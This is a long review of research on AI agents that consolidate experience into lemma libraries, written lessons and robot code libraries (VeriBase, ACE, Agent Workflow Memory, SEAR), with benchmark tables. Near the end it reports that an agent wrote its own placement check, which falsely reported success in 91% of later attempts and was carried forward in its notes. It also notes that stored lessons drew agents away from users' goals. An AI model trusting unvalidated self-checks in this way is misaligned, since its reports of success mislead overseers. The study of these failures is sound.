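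| Benchmark | Test tasks | No library | General library | General and specific libraries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Verina | 81 | 63.0 | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| FVAPPS | 100 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 72.0 |
| VeriContest | 100 | 69.3 | 76.3 | 84.0 |

The general library helped every model on every benchmark. With both libraries, the average time per task fell from 1,117 seconds to 805. The cost of model calls ranged from 33% lower to 58% higher. It can rise because reading library entries can use more tokens than it saves.

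A fourth benchmark, VeriSoftBench, let the researchers compare VeriBase's lemmas with ones written by people. Its tasks come from existing software projects and require only proofs. The researchers removed the projects' supporting lemmas and had VeriBase build replacements from 183 other tasks. On 100 test tasks, average success rose from 56.3% to 77.0%. GLM 5.2 solved 81% with VeriBase's lemmas and 84% with the original ones.

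The researchers also removed parts of the method, using GLM 5.2 on VeriContest:

| What the agent could search | Functions and theorems | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 69 |
| Original solutions | 37,603 | 72 |
| Library without generalisation | 9,964 | 71 |
| Library without harvesting | 17,145 | 65 |
| Full library | 5,940 | 85 |

As in DreamProver, a large unconsolidated library was no better than no library. In the comparison with the original solutions, the construction budgets were also close. Building the two libraries cost about $518, including $444 for solving the original tasks. Generalising and harvesting cost the other $74 and raised success from 72% to 85%.

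### Reuse and budget in VeriBase

Zhang, Li and colleagues examined 661 successful solutions written with both libraries. Of these, 117 named a library function and 173 named a library theorem, including 83 that used a function together with its theorems. These are minimums because the count missed some indirect uses. The results show that lemmas transferred to new tasks, but the researchers did not count how many entries helped with at least two different test tasks. The three models solved many of the same tasks, so an entry used in three solutions may have helped with only one problem.

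The agent had 1,800 seconds per task with or without a library, not counting the time spent building the library. The libraries for the three benchmarks in the main comparison cost about $632 to build, slightly more than the roughly $600 spent on all the baseline runs. That money could have paid for a second baseline attempt at every task. If attempts were independent, this would raise the baseline's average success rate from 63% to 86%, above the 78.5% achieved with both libraries. The real gain would be smaller because failures concentrate on the hardest tasks. It is therefore unclear whether building the libraries was the better investment for these tests, though it becomes a better one as the libraries are used for more tasks.

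### Other lemma libraries

Papers on two other systems from 2026 also report gains from lemma libraries. In *ProofEvolve*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether retrieved proofs have to be relevant to help. On 744 held-out theorems, retrieving relevant proofs from the system's library raised the success rate by about four percentage points, while retrieving random ones gave no improvement. The gain therefore didn't come simply from having more examples in the prompt.

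*CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) verifies computer hardware and removes details specific to one circuit before storing a lemma. When limited to 40 Lean checks per task, it solved 58 of 63 tasks without its library and all 63 with it. However, Yang and colleagues do not describe a separate set of tasks for building the library, so this is weaker evidence that the lemmas help with new circuits.

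*MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing general facts instead of extracting them from solved tasks. GPT-5.1 reads a file from Mathlib and proposes facts that mathematicians take for granted but the library lacks. After filtering and repair, there were 4,028 statements, and several models together proved 1,506 of them. Liu and colleagues tidied up six of the proved lemmas and submitted them to Mathlib. Its maintainers accepted three and rejected one as redundant, and Liu and colleagues did not pursue the other two. One of the accepted lemmas is that two random variables have the same central moments if they are equal with probability 1. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested whether the new lemmas help with later proofs.

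## ACE, Agent Workflow Memory and other written memories: losses from repeated rewriting

DreamProver and VeriBase benefited from consolidating lemmas, and Lean checked every lemma they generalised or merged. Many other agents consolidate their experience into written advice, which no proof checker can verify. Their developers report large gains, but later experiments found that this advice often gets worse when a language model keeps rewriting it, and that agents can do better with records of the original attempts.

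### How agents store lessons as text

Agent Workflow Memory (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), the text-based method that ASI outperformed, stores routines for using websites. A language model judges each attempt and extracts routines from the successful ones. It replaces specific details with blanks, so a request to buy dry cat food yields a routine for finding any product. Routines can also build on one another. For example, after learning to find a place on a map by its name, the agent added steps to get the place's zip code.

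With GPT-4, this agent solved 35.5% of WebArena tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent without human-written routines. The gain was under four points when ASI's developers tested the same method with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) introduced a system that keeps one document of advice and code snippets, which the model revises after each task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) reproduces one of the system's lessons from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The lesson is that colours must match exactly, so an agent asked for "melon berry" should reject berry, melon, coral and other similar shades.

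Rewriting the whole document can destroy most of it in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports an example from running Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. After 60 steps, the document had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without any lessons.

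Their own system, ACE, keeps a list of separate lessons instead. Three separate prompts have the model attempt a task, work out what helped or went wrong, and write short additions to the list. Ordinary code then merges these additions, so the model never has to reproduce the whole list. ACE counts how often the model marked each lesson as helpful or harmful, and it removes near-duplicate lessons by comparing their embeddings.

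Zhang, Hu and colleagues report average gains of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial analysis over strong baselines. They used the same model in all three roles, so the advice did not come from a stronger model.

### One pass or many updates

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested whether such gains last. They had a model consolidate the same experience into lessons, in one version all at once and in another by updating the lessons after each small batch, as a working agent would. On ALFWorld, the simulated household chores, agents did 17 to 38 percentage points worse with the lessons built up in batches. Consolidating each type of task separately also worked better than mixing them, as grouping similar theorems had helped DreamProver.

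On WebShop, Agent Workflow Memory achieved a success rate of 0.64 with lessons from eight examples, but only 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same rate as with no memory.

In a related WebShop run, one bad entry caused much of the harm. Its advice was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, but it included no way to judge suitability. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues deleted this entry and left the other seven unchanged, GPT-5.4-mini's successful purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50, and its page turns fell from 421 to 181.

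### The puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve

One experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The program might have to erase every object except the largest, or recolour the objects inside a frame.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 go repeatedly through 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory, updating its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the puzzles was 52.6%. Bad examples could not explain the decline, because the model received the correct solution every time. When it consolidated all 19 solutions at once, it still solved 18.

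After those ten rounds, the memory held a single lesson: find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside. On a new puzzle, the correct rule was simply to erase every object of colour 6. Simplified, GPT-5.4's two programs for it were:

```python
# Without the lesson: 10 of 10 test grids correct
for obj in find_objects(grid):
    if obj.color == 6:
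        erase(obj)

# With the lesson: 0 of 10 correct
frame = largest(find_objects(grid))
for obj in find_objects(grid):
    if strictly_inside(obj, frame):
        hollow_out(obj)
    else:
        erase(obj)
```

In the example that the researchers illustrate, none of the smaller objects was strictly inside the frame, so the second program erased everything.

The fall from 100% to 52.6% overstates the harm. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model solved, and some of those successes were probably lucky. When they repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with lessons from a single pass and 55.8% with lessons updated puzzle by puzzle. This 14-point gap is a better estimate of the harm from repeated updating.

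They also ran a larger test on 33 puzzles, again with ten runs:

| Memory | Average accuracy (%) | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 58.5 | 33 |
| Lessons after round 1 | 55.1 | 22 |
| Lessons after round 10 | 38.5 | 20 |

Puzzle selection inflates the result in the first row here too, because the researchers kept only puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of its runs without memory. But it can't explain the drop from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first and tenth rounds.

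Longer prompts don't explain the decline either. When the researchers filled the prompt with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

### Agents that manage their own memory

A capable agent might avoid these losses if it could decide for itself what to keep. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave four models full control of their memory through OpenCode, a coding agent. The models could inspect, revise and delete anything they had stored. The table shows their accuracy on 50 test puzzles, in per cent:

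| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and then got worse. Measuring the decline from each model's best score exaggerates it, because the highest of several noisy measurements is partly luck. Comparing the last column with the first, which shows scores with no memory, avoids this problem. After 400 steps, only Claude Sonnet 5 did better than with no memory, by 8 points. GLM 5.2 did equally well, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did 10 points worse, a difference of only five puzzles.

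ACE keeps its lessons separate, but its AppWorld score still fell. After 400 steps, the score was 50 points below its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points below its peak with Claude Sonnet 5.

### How lessons go wrong

One cause is that the model combines tasks that don't belong together. After a puzzle about keeping the objects inside a frame, GPT-5.4 wrote a lesson that included two steps from other kinds of puzzle: finding an object of the same shape outside the frame, then using that object's colour to mark the centre of the one inside. No type of puzzle in the set required this combination. GPT-5.4 could tell the six types apart when it had time. When it could choose what to store, it kept examples of all six, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. It often merged types when it had to write lessons after every batch of eight.

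Rewriting also removes the conditions under which a lesson holds. In one ALFWorld run, GPT-5.4 wrote ten initial lessons, and Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with them. After the much smaller GPT-5-nano had updated the lessons 200 times, Qwen3.5-27B completed 22, compared with 19 without memory. By then, 21 of the 38 lessons began with advice to always light the target object with the desk lamp. This was necessary only in the eight test tasks that involved examining something under a lamp. A stronger model might have made fewer such mistakes.

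Scores based on past usefulness don't necessarily reveal this problem. In ExpeL, an earlier system, lessons gain votes as the model approves or edits them. One lesson started as specific advice on examining an object with a lamp or another tool. After repeated edits, it opened with "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which is useless because an agent would do that anyway. It had 99 votes, more than any other lesson, because it kept the votes for its earlier versions.

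The opposite mistake is overfitting, or learning the details of particular examples instead of the general method. When GPT-5.4 repeatedly saw puzzles of one type, its lessons kept working on those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. An ACE lesson from ALFWorld shows what overfitted advice can look like, although it came from a more varied set of tasks. The lesson is meant for any task in which the agent heats an object and puts it somewhere, but it advises putting the hot mug straight into the cabinet. Other tasks of this type involve different objects, which may belong on a shelf or countertop.

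### Which part of the update does the damage

To separate the causes, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 400 puzzles one at a time and limited what it could do in each update. They then tested it on other puzzles of the same types:

| What the model could do after each puzzle | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0 |
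| Add and delete lessons | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Accuracy without any memory was 38.6%, so 400 rounds of ordinary updates had gained less than five points.

Forbidding the model to rewrite existing lessons, the only difference between the first and third rows, raised accuracy by 20.8 points. Hiding its earlier lessons while it wrote new ones, the only difference between the second and fourth rows, raised accuracy by 20 points, presumably because the model was no longer building on its own mistakes. These two effects are too similar to rank, especially as the paper gives no margin of error for the middle three rows, although Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step.

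The last gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, may be due more to the use of code than to consolidation. The original solutions in the last row were programs. When the researchers stored them as descriptions in ordinary language, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with lessons that the model wrote once and never revised.

Hiding the earlier lessons is impractical because the model can't avoid duplicating lessons it doesn't see. In a version with eight puzzles per update, hiding them produced 4.8 times as many lessons and eventually overfilled the prompt. Making fewer, larger updates is more realistic. With 32 puzzles per update, the ordinary method reached 59.0%.

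### Keeping the records instead

These results suggest a simple baseline for any system that writes lessons: give the agent the records from which the lessons came. Zhang, Lin and colleagues did this on ALFWorld and repeated the test four times. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| What the agent received | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| Records of past tasks | 91.1 | 81.9 |
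| ACE lessons | 75.3 | 60.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1 | 46.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1 | 48.2 |

ACE's lessons clearly helped both models, but the records helped them far more. With GPT-5-mini, the other two methods did slightly worse than using no memory.

A language model had first summarised each record separately, so the experiment shows the harm in merging experience from different tasks, not in shortening the record of a single task. It also compares accuracy without matching the number of tokens, although a full set of records makes a much longer prompt than a list of lessons.

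*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) found that records could also help a small model. Its agent used Qwen 2.5-7B, retrieved the most similar past trajectories without summarising them, and completed 83.6% of ALFWorld tasks. More elaborate memory systems had scored 33.6 to 42.7% with the same model. Ferraz and colleagues acknowledge that these scores come from different papers with different set-ups. Their trajectories also came from a scripted expert, so their agent may have had better examples than the other systems.

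### Lessons that agents ignore

A lesson can help only if the agent acts on it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tampering with agents' stored records and lessons, since spoiling content that an agent relies on should change what it does. The study covered four systems, including ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, with 13 language models.

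The researchers spoiled records by emptying them, shuffling their steps, or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied lessons, corrupted them, or replaced them with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols. In one example, the agent had to find out why a grand duke's wife died. The original lesson was to look up exact names when search results conflict. The researchers replaced it with the statement that literature has various genres and styles.

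Corrupting the records usually lowered performance sharply, while corrupting the lessons usually made little difference, even with larger models. The main exceptions were factual questions that the models could often answer from their own knowledge, where neither mattered much.

Agents might have ignored the lessons because the records were more useful. To check, Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered its success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols had little effect and sometimes improved the results. At least part of the lessons' benefit must have come from something other than the advice, perhaps just from having a block of text in that part of the prompt.

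Some lessons made the agents perform worse. Zhao and colleagues examined tasks that ReasoningBank solved without lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, 62 to 79% of these failures, depending on the website, happened because the lessons drew the agent away from the user's goal.

This fits the puzzle experiments, in which GPT-5.4 followed a bad lesson step by step. Vague advice may be easier to ignore than a detailed recipe that doesn't apply. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the prompt for a model with damaged lessons, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The improved prompt advised the model to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning.

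### Where written lessons do well

ACE beat the records in two of the comparisons on AppWorld. With Qwen3.5-27B and access to correct answers while learning, it solved 76 of 100 tasks, compared with 73 for the best set of records. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no access to correct answers, it solved 74, compared with 70. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show that lessons don't always do worse than records.

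*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that lessons can help. It compares several memory systems using the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. ALFWorld results are the percentage of tasks completed. ScienceWorld results are average progress on school science experiments simulated in text. StreamBench results are average accuracy on medical diagnosis and choosing the right software tool.

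| System | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | StreamBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No memory | 78.4 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| ACE | 97.8 | 91.9 | 75.0 |
| Hippocam | 97.8 | 81.9 | 81.7 |

ACE's lessons also transferred to a different kind of task. Lessons learned only from household chores raised average progress on a set of science experiments from 48.8% to 62.7%.

These results are consistent with those of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who also found that ACE was much better than no memory on ALFWorld. Zeng and colleagues did not include a baseline that only retrieves past records, so their comparison can't show whether writing lessons was the best use of the experience.

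ACE did badly when the agent had to remember facts instead of methods. In a test of recall from long conversations, it got none of the answerable questions right. General advice usually leaves out the names and dates needed to answer such questions.

Zeng and colleagues developed Hippocam to combine summaries with records. When the agent finishes part of a task, a model summarises the work, and later merges older summaries into shorter ones. A bad summary can still mislead the agent, but Hippocam keeps every original message beneath the summary that replaced it, so the agent can retrieve the details when it needs them.

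Zeng and colleagues found that removing either part lowered accuracy. Accuracy at choosing software tools fell from 78.7% to 65.7% without the merging of older summaries, and accuracy on questions about facts that had changed over time fell from 41.0% to 27.0% without access to the original messages. Hippocam also makes extra model calls to keep track of the agent's goals, so some of its lead over other systems may come from that extra computation.

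Agents that work for a long time will need some way to consolidate their records. At 2,000 tokens each, 500 records fill a million-token prompt. An agent could retrieve only the records most similar to its current task, but then it may miss a pattern that runs through hundreds of records. Zhang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that raw records grow without limit and are hard to combine for new purposes. They recommend keeping the records as evidence and consolidating them selectively, instead of after every task.

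### From text to code

Code is better protected against bad rewriting than written lessons are. Suppose a model revises the function `numbers` from the first example and drops the line that removes "n/a". Rerunning the three original tasks, the kind of check that ReGAL makes, would immediately produce an error. Dropping the warning about "n/a" from a written lesson produces no error.

Tests offer less protection against the other failures. The lesson about frames was a correct method for some puzzles, and if it had been stored as a function, it would have passed every test based on those puzzles. GPT-5.4 would still have been wrong to call it on a puzzle about colour. Similarly, a function that always puts a mug in a cabinet passes if every test task asks for that. Skills stored as code therefore still need varied tests and clear conditions for use.

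None of these experiments had a model repeatedly rewrite a library of functions, so they don't show how quickly such a library would deteriorate. The closest evidence is a comparison using records that had not been rewritten, in which GPT-5.4 scored about six points higher when old solutions were stored as code than when they were described in words.

Developers can also test written lessons by running an agent with them, as SELM does before it accepts a change. The text that accompanies code would be worth testing the same way, because running a function can't reveal a misleading description, such as the ones GPT-3.5 wrote for LILO, or a mistaken note, like the ones that robots inherited along with their code in SEAR.

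## SEAR: code libraries inherited by robot agents

The robot agents in the SEAR study keep code and written notes in the same library. Wang and colleagues at Luma AI had five language models write programs for simulated robot arms. Agents could carry a library through more than 200 tasks. Voyager had already saved successful programs as skills, but this study adds controls that help show whether a gain came from the library or from more effort.

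Such controls are rare in robotics. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that program robots, reports that an earlier system, ASPIRE, improved from 14% to 62% on a benchmark when its developers added a skill library. They had also added a tool that records each step of a program and reruns repaired versions, so the library's share of the gain is unknown.

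### The tasks

In a typical task, the agent must get a robot to put a banana in a bowl. It writes a Python program that calls ready-made tools, which find objects in camera images, calculate joint angles and move the arm. The agent runs the program in a simulator, works out what went wrong and revises the code. A separate judge then runs the final program from ten starting positions the agent has never seen. This test uses no language model, so the score depends only on the code.

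There are 330 tasks in five groups:

| Group | Tasks | Content |
|---|---:|---|
| robosuite | 7 | Basic actions, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms |
| LIBERO | 40 | Household tasks with written instructions |
| LIBERO-PRO | 160 | LIBERO tasks with different wording, objects, layouts or goals |
| LIBERO-RIG | 18 | LIBERO tasks with a hidden hardware fault, such as a moved camera |
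| RoboLab | 105 | Cluttered scenes in a different simulator |

An agent with a library works through the first three groups in order, then moves on to either LIBERO-RIG or RoboLab. After each task, the library gains functions and notes from the agent's best program.

### Sustained effort and inheritance

Wang and colleagues compared three ways to spend the same time on a task, which was two hours for RoboLab and one hour for the other groups:

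- **Inherited library:** one full session with the library from all earlier tasks.
- **Empty library:** one full session without anything from earlier tasks.
- **Best of three:** three fresh attempts without a library, each with a third of the time. The judge tests all three programs on a separate set of starting positions, and the one with the best score counts.

The advantage of an inherited library over three short attempts then splits into two parts:

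inherited − best of three = (empty − best of three) + (inherited − empty)

The first bracket is the gain from sustained effort in one long session, and the second is the gain from inheritance. On RoboLab, the model Kimi-k3 scored 51.9% with an inherited library, 30.1% with an empty one and 6.4% with the best of three attempts:

51.9 − 6.4 = (30.1 − 6.4) + (51.9 − 30.1)

45.5 = 23.7 + 21.8

More than half of the 45.5-point gain came from having two uninterrupted hours. Without the middle condition, the whole gain would appear to come from the library. Kimi-k3 works slowly. In the successful sessions with an empty library, its first success came after a median of 88 minutes, and 90% of its 40-minute attempts ended before it had submitted a program.

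The split looks different for other models on RoboLab:

| Model | Best of three (%) | Empty library (%) | Inherited library (%) | Gain from sustained effort | Gain from inheritance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.0 | +4.8 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 | −1.6 | −4.5 |
| Kimi-k3 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 51.9 | +23.7 | +21.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 21.1 | 18.3 | 20.3 | −2.8 | +2.0 |

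GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.6-flash typically had their first success within 40 minutes, so short attempts suited them slightly better than one long session. The fifth model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, completed only 58 of the RoboLab tasks with a library because its provider retired the model. On those tasks, the library added 4.1 points.

The experiment gave agents with and without a library the same number of hours for each task, but it did not match their tokens or computation. The library came from sessions on earlier tasks, so a full run through all the groups took about the same development time with or without it. Someone interested only in RoboLab would have to count the work on the 207 earlier tasks as part of building the library. Without token totals, we can't tell whether another way of improving the scores would have used fewer tokens.

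More attempts can also raise scores a lot when the budget allows full sessions. On RoboLab, the best of three two-hour sessions without a library scored 15 points above a single session. This took three times as long, but it raised scores more than inheriting a library did for every model except Kimi-k3.

### Which models gain from a library

With five models and five groups of tasks, there are 25 comparisons between an inherited and an empty library. The gain depended strongly on how well the model did without one:

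| Success with an empty library | Comparisons | Average gain from inheritance (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Above 80% | 8 | 0.9 |
| 30 to 80% | 15 | 12.0 |
| Below 30% | 2 | 3.0 |

Scores above 80% leave little room for improvement, though a library can still save time. On LIBERO-RIG, Opus reached 96% after 30 minutes with its library and 75% without it, but the two scores were nearly equal by the end of the hour.

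Weak models have more room to improve, but they use their saved code less. On RoboLab, DeepSeek-v4-flash called library code in only 20% of its programs, and Gemini-3.6-flash called most of its skills just once. A sixth model, Inkling-small, was so weak that its three libraries held 0, 2 and 6 skills after 47 tasks, and the researchers withdrew it from the comparison.

The low group contains only two comparisons, both from RoboLab, so its average is a rough estimate at best. One extreme result raises the middle group's average. Gemini-3.6-flash gained 46.6 points on LIBERO-RIG, but it had only two runs with a library, and their scores were far apart. Without this comparison, the middle group's average is 9.5 points.

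Most conditions had only three runs, and two runs of the same set-up, DeepSeek-v4-flash with inherited libraries, differed by 20.9 points. Wang and colleagues therefore checked how often a rerun would look like an improvement. In 276 combinations of model and task, the first two runs without a library had failed completely. A third run without a library had some success in 22.5% of these combinations, compared with 32.5% for a run with a library. So most of the apparent breakthroughs would have happened anyway, but the library added about 10 percentage points. Across the other 1,234 combinations, its advantage over a rerun was about 8 points.

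A library may also need time to become useful. In the early part of RoboLab, Kimi-k3 did 26 points worse with its library than without it, so a short test would have made the library look harmful. Later in the sequence, as grasping routines accumulated, Kimi-k3 did 24 to 35 points better with the library.

### Model strength in other kinds of work

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, found a similar pattern outside robotics. They gave three models 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, which included software repair, web research and customer service. Each model used five methods of learning from experience, among them ACE and ReasoningBank. The tasks came in three arrangements: each benchmark with its own memory, one benchmark after another with a shared memory, or all benchmarks mixed together. This made 15 combinations per model:

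| Model | Without learning (%) | Average gain (points) | Combinations that improved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8 | −0.6 | 4 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6 | +2.4 | 14 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9 | +1.2 | 13 of 15 |

As in SEAR, the model in the middle gained most, though the differences are much smaller. Yan and colleagues suggest that a weaker model fails too often to collect useful experience. That can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.4 had the highest starting score of the three models on AppWorld, 44.6%, and did worse in all 15 combinations. Claude Opus 4.7 started at 41.2% and improved in 14. Yan and colleagues caution that their ranking of the models applies only to this set-up.

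Weak models may also fail to use what is in the library. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this on SkillsBench in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. The small model Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its attempts and followed the skill's guidance in 14% of those. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded one in 96% of attempts and followed it in 76%. In one mistake, Qwen3-32B found the right skill but combined the request to load it with another action, so the system did not recognise the request.

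In the study, Qwen3-235B improved the most on software repair, gaining 19.3 points after solving 20.7% of tasks at the start. Qwen3-32B started at 3.6% and gained 4.4 points, while Opus 4.6 started at 74.2% and gained 2.6. These figures use the best of three sources of updates for each model, so they are somewhat optimistic.

### Swapping libraries

GPT-5.6-sol was an exception to SEAR's pattern. Without a library it solved 46.9% of RoboLab, in the range where libraries usually help, yet its own library lowered the score. To find out whether the problem was the model or the library, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol libraries written by other models:

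| Library given to GPT-5.6-sol | Success on RoboLab (%) |
|---|---:|
| None | 46.9 |
| Its own | 42.4 |
| Kimi-k3's | 55.7 |
| Claude Opus 5's | 60.6 |

For each task, GPT-5.6-sol received the library as it was just before the other model attempted that task, so the library could not contain that model's solution. The time limit was the usual two hours. The researchers ran all 105 tasks three times with each of the two borrowed libraries, 630 sessions in total.

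This is strong evidence that a library's content matters, because the model, tasks and time were the same. GPT-5.6-sol scored 18 points higher with Opus's library than with its own, while its scores in the original conditions varied by only a point or two between runs. It could clearly use a good library, although it had not written one itself. With Kimi-k3's library, it scored higher than Kimi-k3 itself, which got 51.9%.

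GPT-5.6-sol's own library mostly contained recipes for locating objects and had few checks on whether the gripper was holding anything. But grasping was the main difficulty on RoboLab. Among attempts where the program recorded the gripper's width, the gripper had closed on nothing in 78% of the failures and 18% of the successes. GPT-5.6-sol also reused distances and thresholds from earlier tasks, and kept adjusting them after they had failed in a new scene.

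The other two libraries dealt with grasping directly. Kimi-k3's library had routines for checking how far the gripper had closed, turning it to match an object and pinching the object from the right direction. Opus's library had tools for measuring objects, including their height and rim shape. Its notes also tended to include reasons, as in "measure the hang, do not assume it".

The experiment used one selected library from each of the other models, so another library by Opus might have helped less. Opus had also read the simulator's scene files in 1,533 of 1,743 RoboLab sessions. The rules allowed this, but a real robot can't look up an object's exact shape. Some of what GPT-5.6-sol inherited may have come from these files.

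Other studies disagree about how well libraries transfer between models. In *EvoMoSkill* (2026), written skills transferred from another model improved results over having no skills in all 18 transfers, by 3 to 50 points. Unlike in SEAR, each model always did best with the library trained for it. *GRASP* (2026) found a trade-off on medical tasks. When gpt-oss-120b used GPT-5.4's library instead of its own, its success rate rose from 56.3% to 77.8% on new types of task but fell from 88.8% to 76.0% on familiar types.

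A skill developed on one model can also badly hurt another model's performance. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol's score on a set of questions fell from 62.0% to 13.6% when it used a skill developed on the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The skill made it put a worksheet of extracted facts in the answer field.

Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing which model wrote the updates shifted the average gain by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The gains were small, at most 8.2 points on average, which left little room for differences between models. SEAR's libraries also had much longer to diverge, since each drew on over 200 tasks before RoboLab began.

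### What carries over to new tasks

The most useful entries in SEAR were general routines for gripping and moving. On one LIBERO task, a bowl was wider than the gripper could open, so Opus wrote a skill that pinches the rim. In outline, such a skill might look like this:

```python
def pinch_rim(bowl):
    rim = fit_circle(top_edge(bowl))
    point = nearest_point(rim, gripper_position())
    turn_gripper(across_edge(rim, point))
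    lower_to(point)
    close_gripper()
```

The function measures the rim each time, so it can work for bowls of other sizes and in other positions. A program that moved the gripper to stored coordinates would work only if the next bowl stood in the same spot. Wang and colleagues found that 66 later programs reused the rim-pinch skill directly by importing it, whereas nearly all of LEGO-Prover's lemmas were used in only one proof.

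Such a routine can determine whether a task succeeds. In one RoboLab task, Kimi-k3 had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without a library, its program turned the gripper to the angle recorded for the banana, the fingers came down on top of the banana, and all ten tests failed. With the library, the program used a skill from an earlier banana task to find the banana's long axis and pinch across it, and all ten tests succeeded.

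Some skills also worked in a new simulator. RoboLab tasks run on a different physics engine and use different robot commands from the earlier groups of tasks, but about half of Opus's RoboLab programs and two fifths of Kimi-k3's used skills imported from those earlier groups. These skills were mostly for grasping and for controlling the arm's movement. The other three models almost never imported skills across simulators.

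The agents made little use of most skills. In the first half of RoboLab, Opus's programs imported 202 different skills 660 times. But its libraries for RoboLab held 306 to 322 skills each, and a typical final program used five of them. Together, the final programs imported only 16 to 21% of the skills in a library. DeepSeek-v4-flash never reused 51 to 71% of its skills. Libraries also accumulated 96 to 133 skills that newer versions had replaced.

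Import counts don't measure use of the inherited notes. Between 83 and 93% of Opus's programs contained names that came from these notes and did not appear in the matching programs written without a library. DeepSeek-v4-flash gained 18 points on LIBERO-PRO while importing library code in only a third of its programs, so the notes may have contributed to that gain too.

Complete solutions transferred much less well than routines. Wang and colleagues ran Opus's finished LIBERO programs unchanged under new conditions. The programs succeeded in 94.4% of tests from new starting positions, 66.0% with hardware faults and 47.7% when the wording, objects, layout or goal changed. Among the hardware faults, a moved or altered camera reduced success the most, to 9%, because the programs calculate positions from an assumed camera angle and never check it. Success was 90% with the other seven faults, because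 the programs look for the object again before each movement and can correct their course.

A further experiment tested whether better routines help with scenes that an agent has never practised. The agent worked in a mode called self-exploration, in which it invents its own exercises and has no instructions or judge. One Opus agent gradually built a single program that could interpret many instructions and call shared routines. The researchers tested four saved versions of this program on the same 44 tasks. Success rose from 15.5% with the earliest version to 31.6% with the latest, and from 5.8% to 22.5% on the 12 tasks from scenes the agent had never explored.

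The improvement on unexplored scenes depended on whether the program already had working versions of the routines a task required. It succeeded 52% of the time when it had all of them, but 1% of the time when the task needed a routine that had never worked, such as taking an object out of a container. These results come from a single run.

### Inherited errors

Agents that inherit a library inherit its mistakes along with its skills. In one self-exploration run, Opus had to write its own check for whether it had placed an object correctly. It tuned the check on 16 attempts, three of which had failed, and in all three the object had not moved. Even a check that only tested whether the object had moved would have classified all 16 correctly, but it would also have accepted an object dropped in the wrong place.

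The check reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. The program stopped whenever the check reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent recorded the check's result as established in its notes, so all its later sessions started from the same mistake. The run succeeded in only 4.6% of tests, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same set-up but without this check.

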